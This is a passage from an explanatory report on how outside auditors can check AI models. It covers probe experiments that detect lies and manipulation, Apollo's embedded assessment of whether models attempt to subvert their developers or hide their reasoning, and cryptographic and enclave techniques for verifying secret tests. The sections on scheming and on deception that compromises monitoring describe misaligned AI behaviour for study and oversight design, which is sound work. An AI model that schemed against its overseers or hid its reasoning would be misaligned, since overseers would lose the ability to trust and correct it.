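METR lacked access to the research model but got more transcripts when it asked for them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studied whether one kind of resource can make up for another by varying how far into a model the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how much computing power the auditor's method uses.

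In each of their simulated audits, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor's method. The researchers train it on models for which they know the right answer, then test it on new cases. They repeat this for many combinations of resources and record the probe's best performance with each. Combinations that give equal performance form a "level curve". Suppose a probe does equally well with 100 queries and only the model's answers, or with 25 queries and the numerical scores behind the answers. An auditor with 25 queries and the scores could then trade the scores for 75 more queries. If no number of queries makes up for the missing scores, no such trade is possible.

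| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
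| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | Separation of manipulated from honest responses | Separation of lies from honest replies |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access, especially to early hidden layers | The first step into the hidden layers |

A model's hidden layers are the stages of calculation between its input and output. The researchers gave the probes access to these layers in order, starting with the layer nearest the output.

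The fairness result makes sense because the auditor is estimating a property of the model's outputs. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor who tests the model on 50 random people from each group will measure that gap with a standard error of about 10 points. Testing 5,000 from each reduces the error to about one point. Looking inside the model does little to reduce the number of people needed for that precision.

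In the manipulation task, the dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to some other input. The substitute can look normal because the model did produce it. The early layers still contain detailed information about the input, which is presumably why a probe with access to them can detect that the response belongs to a different query. A developer willing to swap answers might also fake the contents of the layers, so an auditor would need some assurance that they were genuine.

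For lies, most of the benefit of access came from giving the probe access to a first hidden layer, while more data and computing power helped modestly. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie absent from their training data, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power still did. They also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model queries did not.

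Negotiators can't yet use these results to decide how much each kind of access is worth. The fairness audits used simple classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, and the researchers trained their probe on 1,155 models whose true fairness gap was known, which a real auditor can't do. The scores are also lower limits on what an auditor could achieve with each set of resources, since someone might design a better probe. The experiments did not vary access to documents or logs, which were METR's main evidence in the Hugging Face case.

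However, they weaken a developer's case for dismissing a fairness audit merely because the auditor saw only the model's outputs. They also weaken the case for offering unlimited queries instead of internal access when the auditor suspects manipulation.

### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can't learn some things about a developer by querying its models, such as whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It wants outside experts to examine the training, including intermediate versions of the model, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

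This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit them. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo's part is a four-month pilot with a team of six. Its assessment is organised around four claims, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz:

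- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A report that makes specific claims is easier to use than a general statement that an auditor examined a company, because readers can see what evidence is needed to support each claim. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempted subversion. If its method caught every attempt, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 1,000, which would still allow up to a thousand attempts in a million records. If the method caught only 80% of attempts, the limit would rise to about one in 800. If models could hide their reasoning altogether, finding no attempts would show very little. The claim about internal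 use therefore depends on the claim about detectability.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

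These terms are better for outsiders than a general right to redact anything non-public. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

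The main objection to embedding is that auditors may lose their independence in exchange for access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a bar would protect secrets, but it would leave an evaluator dependent on a single company for access.

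Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Apollo's *Our Norms* bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating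 it.

Rules about money don't remove an evaluator's need to stay on good terms with the developer, and NPR describes their relationship as lopsided. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Outsiders can't see what those judgement calls changed, and an evaluator who stays for four months will face more of them than one who stays for six days.

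The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest where that risk is worth taking. Outside auditors can measure a model's fairness if they have enough queries, so embedding them in the company adds little. Embedding them would help more with Apollo's claim about training incentives, because the evidence consists of training records that exist only inside OpenAI.

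## Cryptographic proofs and double-blind evaluations: checking a test without seeing it

Embedded evaluators see a developer's secrets, so the developer has to trust them not to leak anything, and outsiders have to trust what they report. With cryptography or special hardware, a computer can instead run a secret test or model and produce evidence that it did so as promised.

### What developers and auditors hide from each other

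Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. Let $P_M$ and $P_E$ be the information that the model's developer and the evaluator want to keep private, and $R_M$ and $R_E$ the information that each requires from the other. The problem is mutual when

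$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing.$$

A developer usually wants to hide its model's weights, architecture, training methods and safeguards. An auditor may need access to some of these, such as a copy of the model without safeguards, to measure the most harm the model could do. The auditor wants to hide its questions and perhaps its scoring method. The developer does not need to read the questions, but it wants assurance that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor work, but this would reveal the test.

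In practice, auditors usually send their questions through the developer's interface, and Bucknall and his co-authors doubt that outsiders can verify a developer's promise not to keep those questions. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle test use a separate "semi-private" set of puzzles to test commercial models because they assume those puzzles may leak.

Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen case to show why an auditor might also hide its scoring method. Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, which the company could hardly have arranged without knowing the test procedure in detail. The example supports varying test conditions secretly, but it gives little support for hiding a cut-off, because the legal limits on emissions were public and knowing them did not help the software detect a test.

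Bucknall and his co-authors also consider two objections to letting evaluators keep their methods private. The first is that the public can't judge the quality of a hidden evaluation. They reply that an official body could accredit evaluators. The second is that developers who know auditors' methods can help them do better work. After reading an audit by ARC, the organisation that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and his co-authors reply that giving the auditor more access would bring many of the same benefits while compromising its independence less.

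A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each side what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control to it. Cryptographers try to design checks that don't need an intermediary.

### Committing to a secret grader

Suppose an auditor wants to keep its grader secret but prove that it used the same grader throughout. It can start with a commitment, a published fingerprint that fixes a secret file without revealing it. The auditor puts the grader's program, model weights and cut-off into a file $G$, adds a long random number $r$, and publishes

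$$c = H(G, r).$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string or to recover a file from its string. If the auditor later shows $G$ and $r$ to a court, the court can recompute $c$ from them and confirm that it has the original file.

The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could discover a cut-off with two decimal places by hashing all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and seeing which one matched the auditor's commitment.

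The auditor can also commit to 12,000 test prompts at once with a Merkle tree, made by hashing the prompts in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results until one string remains. To reveal a single prompt, the auditor supplies the 14 hashes that link it to the published string. An inspector could therefore check a random hundred prompts while the rest stayed secret.

A commitment prevents the auditor from quietly changing the cut-off after seeing the scores, for example from 0.5 to 0.9 to let a model pass. However, the auditor could commit to both cut-offs in separate files and later open only the convenient one, so outsiders would need a rule that allows only one commitment per test. The commitment also doesn't show that the auditor used the committed file to calculate the published score.

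### Proving the score

A zero-knowledge proof can fill that gap, because it shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Here the statement is that the auditor knows a file $G$ and a number $r$ that match the commitment, and that running $G$ on a given set of responses produces a harmful share of 0.8%. The procedure, somewhat simplified, has five steps:

1. The auditor publishes the commitment $c$.
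2. It runs the grader and records every intermediate number, from the first multiplication to the final count.
3. Software rewrites the run as equations. One might state that a weight times an input equals the recorded product, and another that a response counts as harmful because its score exceeds the cut-off.
4. The auditor commits to the recorded numbers, so that it can't adjust them later.
5. A checker picks random numbers, and the auditor answers questions that depend on them. If any equation is false, the answers will almost certainly fail the check.

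A few random questions are enough because the software encodes the equations as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the checker picks a point at random from $N$ possibilities, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

$$\frac{d}{N}.$$

With a degree of about a million ($2^{20}$) and $2^{124}$ possible points, that is $2^{-104}$, or less than one in $10^{31}$.

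The answers could reveal something about $G$, so the auditor masks them with random numbers that don't affect the check. In most modern systems, the auditor also derives the checker's "random" numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later.

A proof about the grader does not establish which model produced the responses. If the developer secretly supplied responses from a safer model, the grader's score would be correct but worthless as evidence about the chatbot. To rule this out, the developer would also have to commit to its model and prove that the responses came from it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme like this, in which a developer publishes a test result with a proof and a hash of the model's weights. Users could later ask for a proof that the replies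 they received came from the same weights.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a developer's model from the auditor, but on its own it can't hide the auditor's questions from the developer. Whoever generates the proof needs both the secret program and its inputs, which here are the model and the questions. Bucknall and his co-authors make this criticism of the scheme by South and colleagues, which assumes that the developer can see the whole audit.

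### Proofs for large models

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, an April 2026 proposal for checking a hidden model that assesses grant applications, still called cryptographic proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Two systems released that November have made this judgement outdated.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, on one graphics processor. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents in computing. Anthropic's FlashProve handled a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about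 110 tokens per second on one H100, a common data-centre chip. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The table compares them with two earlier systems, using figures that Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, collected for those.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 | Yes |
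| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 22 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

Proving is still far slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own software takes to compute them. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as a standard program needs to read the same text. But safety tests are small compared with commercial use. If each of 12,000 prompts, together with its reply, filled 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need about 31 hours on one H100 to prove the whole test, so computing time alone is no longer a good reason to dismiss proofs for an audit of this size.

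Sable can't be used for now because the grader is secret. Each proof reveals a little about the grader's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. If each response needed a separate proof, an auditor would pass that number during its second test of 12,000 prompts. Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, which many developers also want to protect. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other restrictions. The system works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token, and with at most 1,024 tokens of context. Someone who timed the proofs might also learn something about the weights. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of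 parameters. No published demonstration covers a model of that size or the long sessions in which agents use tools.

The proofs in both new systems also cover a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimal arithmetic, and its results can change with the hardware or the number of requests it handles together. A proof needs exact equations, so both systems use a version of the model with only whole numbers. In Solberg's account of FlashProve's tests, the whole-number model's preferred next token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

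Small differences like these add up over a reply. If two models have a 93.2% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, they will agree on all of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. FlashProve offers a check that tolerates some deviations but gives weaker assurance.

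An audit reports averages, which converting a model to whole numbers may affect less than it affects individual replies. Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge test. That difference is small for a knowledge test, but a safety rule with a pass mark of 1% needs more precision.

The difference matters much less for a grader, because no customer uses the original. The auditor can adopt the whole-number version as its official grader and measure that version's error rates.

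Song proposes a way to prove that replies from the software companies actually run were computed correctly. The system checks a random sample of the model's calculations and allows for normal rounding. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the calculation is wrong, $k$ independent checks will all miss the errors with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. With half the calculation wrong and 105 checks, that probability is $2^{-105}$. Even if a cheat can make $2^{64}$ attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is still tiny.

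By default, however, the system gives no guarantee if less than half of the calculation is wrong. Comparing a score with a cut-off is a tiny part of a grader's work, so a sampled proof could easily miss a change there unless it always checked that step. So far, Song, an independent researcher, has proved complete replies under the intended sampling only for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and has not finished proving that the latest version hides everything it should.

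Proof systems also have a gap between theory and code. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match, and that somebody has to compare them by hand. Outsiders can do this because the code is public. Another company, Attestable, claims to prove replies from a large model at 53 tokens per second, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that as of 12 August the company had not disclosed its proof system, so outsiders could not assess whether a false proof would pass.

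### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave can hide both the model and the questions. It is a computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. Each side sends its secrets to the enclave instead of to the other side.

Before doing so, both need to know what software the enclave is running, and Trask and colleagues explain how they find out. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a key for signing messages. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains these hashes and a fresh number from the user. The fresh number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the hashes with the expected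 ones, and sends data only if they match.

The comparison is useful only if the user knows which program a hash belongs to. Ideally, anyone can build the software from its public source code and get an identical file with the same hash. Without such reproducible builds, users learn that the enclave is running some fixed program but not what that program does.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for safety tests around this technology. They set six security goals:

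- **Model verifiability:** the attestation identifies the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** it ties the result to an approved version of the test.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and test data stay secret.
- **Transparency:** the public can see fingerprints of the enclave's software, the model and the test.
- **Statelessness:** nothing from one session remains for the next.
- **Output verifiability:** users can confirm that a later reply came from the audited model.

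The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test's code and data. The auditor and developer then send their encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither side's code can tamper with the rest of the system. The enclave releases one overall result and publishes an attestation in a public log. The developer would also have to run its commercial service in enclaves that check the model's weights against the audited ones, which would stop it from passing the audit with one model and selling another.

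If the model is too big for the test enclave, the developer can have an enclave compress it first and attest that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues say this helps convince others that an audit of the small version is a valid approximation. The attestation shows where the small version came from, but outsiders would still need evidence that the two versions behave alike.

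The researchers tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave, which could use only ordinary processors. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Compressed | Compressed | Uncompressed |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
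| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio between the cores without an enclave and the graphics processor. At the enclave's speed, generating 12,000 replies of 200 tokens would take about 15 days.

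Newer chips have removed most of this overhead for models that fit on one graphics processor. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for enclaves on an H100. Song cites measurements of 2.9% when the chip handles 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handles one.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon both supplied the security hardware and operated the cloud. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and noze notes that the H100's guarantees don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that outsiders can choose which attestation to believe. But this makes leaks more likely, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the secrets.

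### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of this approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its commercial models. DeepMind's partners were MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined (a non-profit that develops privacy software) and AVERI (an AI auditing research institute). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the purpose to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam begins. The announcement came with a technical paper by Trask and colleagues.

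OpenMined had run a small trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, using the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The evaluator could see the model's architecture in that trial. The new trial involved secrets that both sides had real reasons to protect.

MLCommons supplied prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed. The prompts covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with a single H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, which its staff then judged. In a separate test, the Singapore institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

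Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
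4. If their programs need to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise with.
5. Both upload their real files and code, with any secret passages of code blacked out for the other party.
6. Each party reviews the other's visible code, checks the enclave's assurance about the hidden passages, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

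Neither party wants to approve code it can't read, so in step 6 the enclave checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list. The list might include adding two arrays of numbers, but no operation that sends data over a network. A passage that uses only listed operations can't send the prompts or the weights out of the enclave, whatever else it does.

This check protects secrets but does little to show whether the hidden code is correct. An evaluator could use only approved arithmetic to write code that halves the count of harmful replies. The evaluator could also set the cut-off at 0.9 instead of 0.5, because both versions use the same comparison.

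The pilot did not fully apply the check because the developers of Gemini's software would have had to rebuild it from publicly available components, which the team judged too difficult. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code was therefore neither inspected nor covered by the approved list.

Trask and colleagues report two other weaknesses. Google publishes the expected hashes for the enclave's operating system, and the source code is open, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact files because the process uses private signing keys. The partners also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

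With these limits, the pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. The case for enclaves assumes that the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud operator and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. Isaac and his co-authors write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which fairly describes how the system should work. The pilot probably gave good protection against accidental leaks into training data, but an outsider who suspected Google of cheating could not rule it out from the published evidence.

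The paper doesn't report safety scores, the number of prompts, or any measurement of how accurately AVERI's staff judged the replies. It is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test together, but it gives outsiders no new information about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. They also need to extend the method to models that run on many chips at once.

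### The techniques and the five questions

| Question | Commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the theory sound? | No help | No help | No help |
| Does the code implement it? | Fixes the code for a later inspector | Shows that the committed code ran, whether or not it follows the theory | Identifies the code, which a reviewer then has to read |
| Is it calibrated correctly? | Stops later changes to the settings | Only with a further proof about labelled cases | Only if the enclave also runs labelled cases |
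| Was it run as stated, with all runs reported? | Can expose a swapped file | Covers the run it describes | Covers the run it describes, and a public log can reveal others |
| Does the result support the safety claim? | No help | Can tie the result to a particular model | Can tie the result to the model that users receive |

These techniques are best at verifying that a particular run happened as stated, but they don't automatically reveal other runs. In the Cambridge prototype, the same compressed model gave toxic replies to 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of prompts in three set-ups, partly because the software chose words at random. A developer could run the same attested audit three times and publish only the best result.

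The Cambridge design partly solves this problem because the enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, before it receives the secret files. If the enclave also could not continue until the public log had recorded the start, outsiders could count the runs that began but never produced a result.

None of the techniques can show that a hidden grader is accurate. A grader that labels every response safe would still have a valid commitment, proof and attestation. Someone has to test the grader on cases with known answers.

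### Calibration checks inside an enclave

The enclave that runs a secret grader could also measure the grader's errors. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would collect responses from the audited chatbot and have people label them as harmful or harmless. It would encrypt the labelled responses and send them to the enclave, which would shuffle them among the real test responses. The grader couldn't treat the labelled responses differently because nothing in its input would identify them. The enclave would then publish four totals: how many labelled responses were harmful, how many of those the grader missed, how many were harmless, and how many of those it flagged.

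These totals reveal almost nothing about the grader. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the two error counts contain at most about 20 bits of information, far too little to build a copy. The body would have to keep its labelled cases secret from the grader's maker, which could otherwise train the grader on them. The auditor would also have to limit the number of checks, because someone who chose the responses and ran thousands of checks might gradually learn how the grader behaves.

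A useful check needs a lot of labelled cases. Suppose the grader flags 400 of 12,000 real responses, or 3.3%. Among 500 harmful and 500 harmless labelled cases, it misses 50 and wrongly flags 10. The correction formula given earlier in this report puts the true harmful share at

$$\frac{0.033 + 0.98 - 1}{0.98 + 0.90 - 1} \approx 1.5\%.$$

But uncertainty about the false-unsafe rate alone gives this estimate a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Cutting that margin to 0.3 points would require people to label about 10,000 harmless cases, and no cryptographic technique would reduce that work.

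An enclave could also show whether a secret cut-off affects the verdict. It could recalculate the verdict with every cut-off between, say, 0.5 and 0.95 and publish which ones the model passes. If the model passed at all of them, outsiders would have little need to know which one the auditor had used. If the verdict depended on the cut-off, the enclave could release a random sample of the responses that decided it to reviewers bound by confidentiality. They would label the responses without seeing the scores, and the auditor would publish how many they considered harmful.

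For a relative grade like AILuminate's, the enclave could run labelled responses from every system, including the reference system, and publish the totals side by side.

Auditors could do most of this with zero-knowledge proofs instead, and outsiders would not have to trust a chip manufacturer. But the grader's owner would see the labelled cases while generating the proof. The owner would therefore have to commit to the grader before receiving the cases, and each set of cases could safely be used only once.

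All these checks depend on the labels. If the labellers count medical advice as harmless whenever it carries a disclaimer, as AILuminate's instructions do, a grader that makes the same mistake will appear accurate. The independent body should therefore publish its labelling rules and report how often its labellers disagreed. Outsiders would also need to know how it chose the cases, because a grader that does well on short, blunt replies may do badly on long ones. Running the test in an enclave shows only that the error rate is correct for the chosen cases.

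## What auditors are asked to disclose: reporting standards and audit laws

An enclave can publish a grader's error rates, but only if someone makes the auditor run the check. Several bodies have written guidance on what evaluators should disclose, and some of it covers graders, but it is voluntary. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028. However, its law is mainly about whether a company follows its own safety policy, and it leaves most testing details to the developer and the auditor.

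### What evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for auditors to fill in alongside their results, covering who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. On each subject, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

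The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025 to find out how much of this evaluators already report. Each report got 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. All 20 described their methods, but only three did so comprehensively. Seven gave some information about access and resources, and three gave some about selection, payment or conflicts of interest. No report was comprehensive on either of these two subjects.

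Thirteen of the reports came from developers testing their own models, so many had no outside auditor whose selection they could describe. The three reports that scored above zero for selection and payment all came from developers, and their disclosures mostly concerned people hired to provide a human comparison. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero on this, although readers of outside evaluations most need to know who paid for them and on what terms. METR has since become more open, and disclosed such terms for its Hugging Face investigation.

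The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report gets full marks for disclosing its review process if it states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. None of the 20 reports explained when its results would go out of date, for instance after further fine-tuning by the developer.

Even a completed audit card might not reveal a badly calibrated grader. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to more specialised guidance for the details of each testing method. They also leave open who should see a card, and acknowledge that readers may have trouble checking whether its entries are true.

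### Guidance on graders and calibration

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, is more specific about graders. It recommends that evaluators make clear the equation or code behind each score. If a language model does the grading, they should give its version and prompt, and if people do it, the instructions those people received. Evaluators should also report how far people checked the automated scores, because a grader can consistently err in one direction.

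MLCommons falls well short of this with AILuminate. It keeps the grader secret so that developers can't copy it. The Canadian guide acknowledges that developers can optimise for known methods, but it calls for better methods in response and doesn't list graders among the things to withhold.

The guide lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to keep back: dangerous content, attack techniques that would help criminals, and test questions that could contaminate training. It does not list trade secrets, so an evaluator that followed it would have little excuse for hiding a cut-off used to calculate a score.

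Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding a large proportion of the test questions but describing them in as much detail as is safe, including the languages, the kinds of task and the date of creation. If the questions are dangerous, evaluators can instead explain how they created and validated them, and perhaps supply invented examples. Evaluators can also share results in different detail with different audiences. The developer may need a full account of a successful attack to fix the fault, and a government institute may receive it under controls, while the public gets only a general description.

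The guide also asks evaluators to publish confidence intervals. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 doesn't show that another model is better.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which Canada belongs, gives more practical advice on calibration. Its guide builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and like that draft calls for tests that allow fair comparisons, reflect real use and keep costs under control. The network says evaluators should compare a grader's decisions with human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators may also use several graders and measure how often the graders agree.

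The network also wants evaluators to divide their questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise an evaluator could report only the best score from many settings, the same problem as with Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena.

This split makes the final score fairer but less precise. A score of 83% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points on 100 questions and about 15 points on 25. The network therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more. An auditor with a small secret test may not have enough questions to follow the advice.

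Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, so that others can assess whether the test was fair. But the guide doesn't specify who those others are. It mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, both of which many safety audits depend on.

### What a higher assurance level adds

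Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence readers should have in each audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor sees and how long the audit lasts.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The system through its interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
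| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety records and staff interviews | Problems in areas it didn't sample, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

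The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-2 a near-term goal, AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being.

Moving up a level mostly lets the auditor, not the public, check more. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for how it works. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, which can reveal that the company reported only the favourable ones. Readers of the published report can't repeat the tests themselves, but they can learn from the level which kinds of error the auditor has not ruled out. For example, a hospital that sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditor may have missed a gap between the developer's written policy and its practice.

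The levels also describe how thoroughly an auditor examined the company, not how well the auditor tested its own tools. An auditor could spend a year at a developer and read every safety document, and still use a badly calibrated grader.

That becomes less likely at AAL-3, where an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit, and someone other than the developer pays for it. At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies check the company, so one team's faulty grader would be less likely to mislead the others. AAL-4 also relies partly on open-source tools, which the public could inspect.

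### Illinois's audit law

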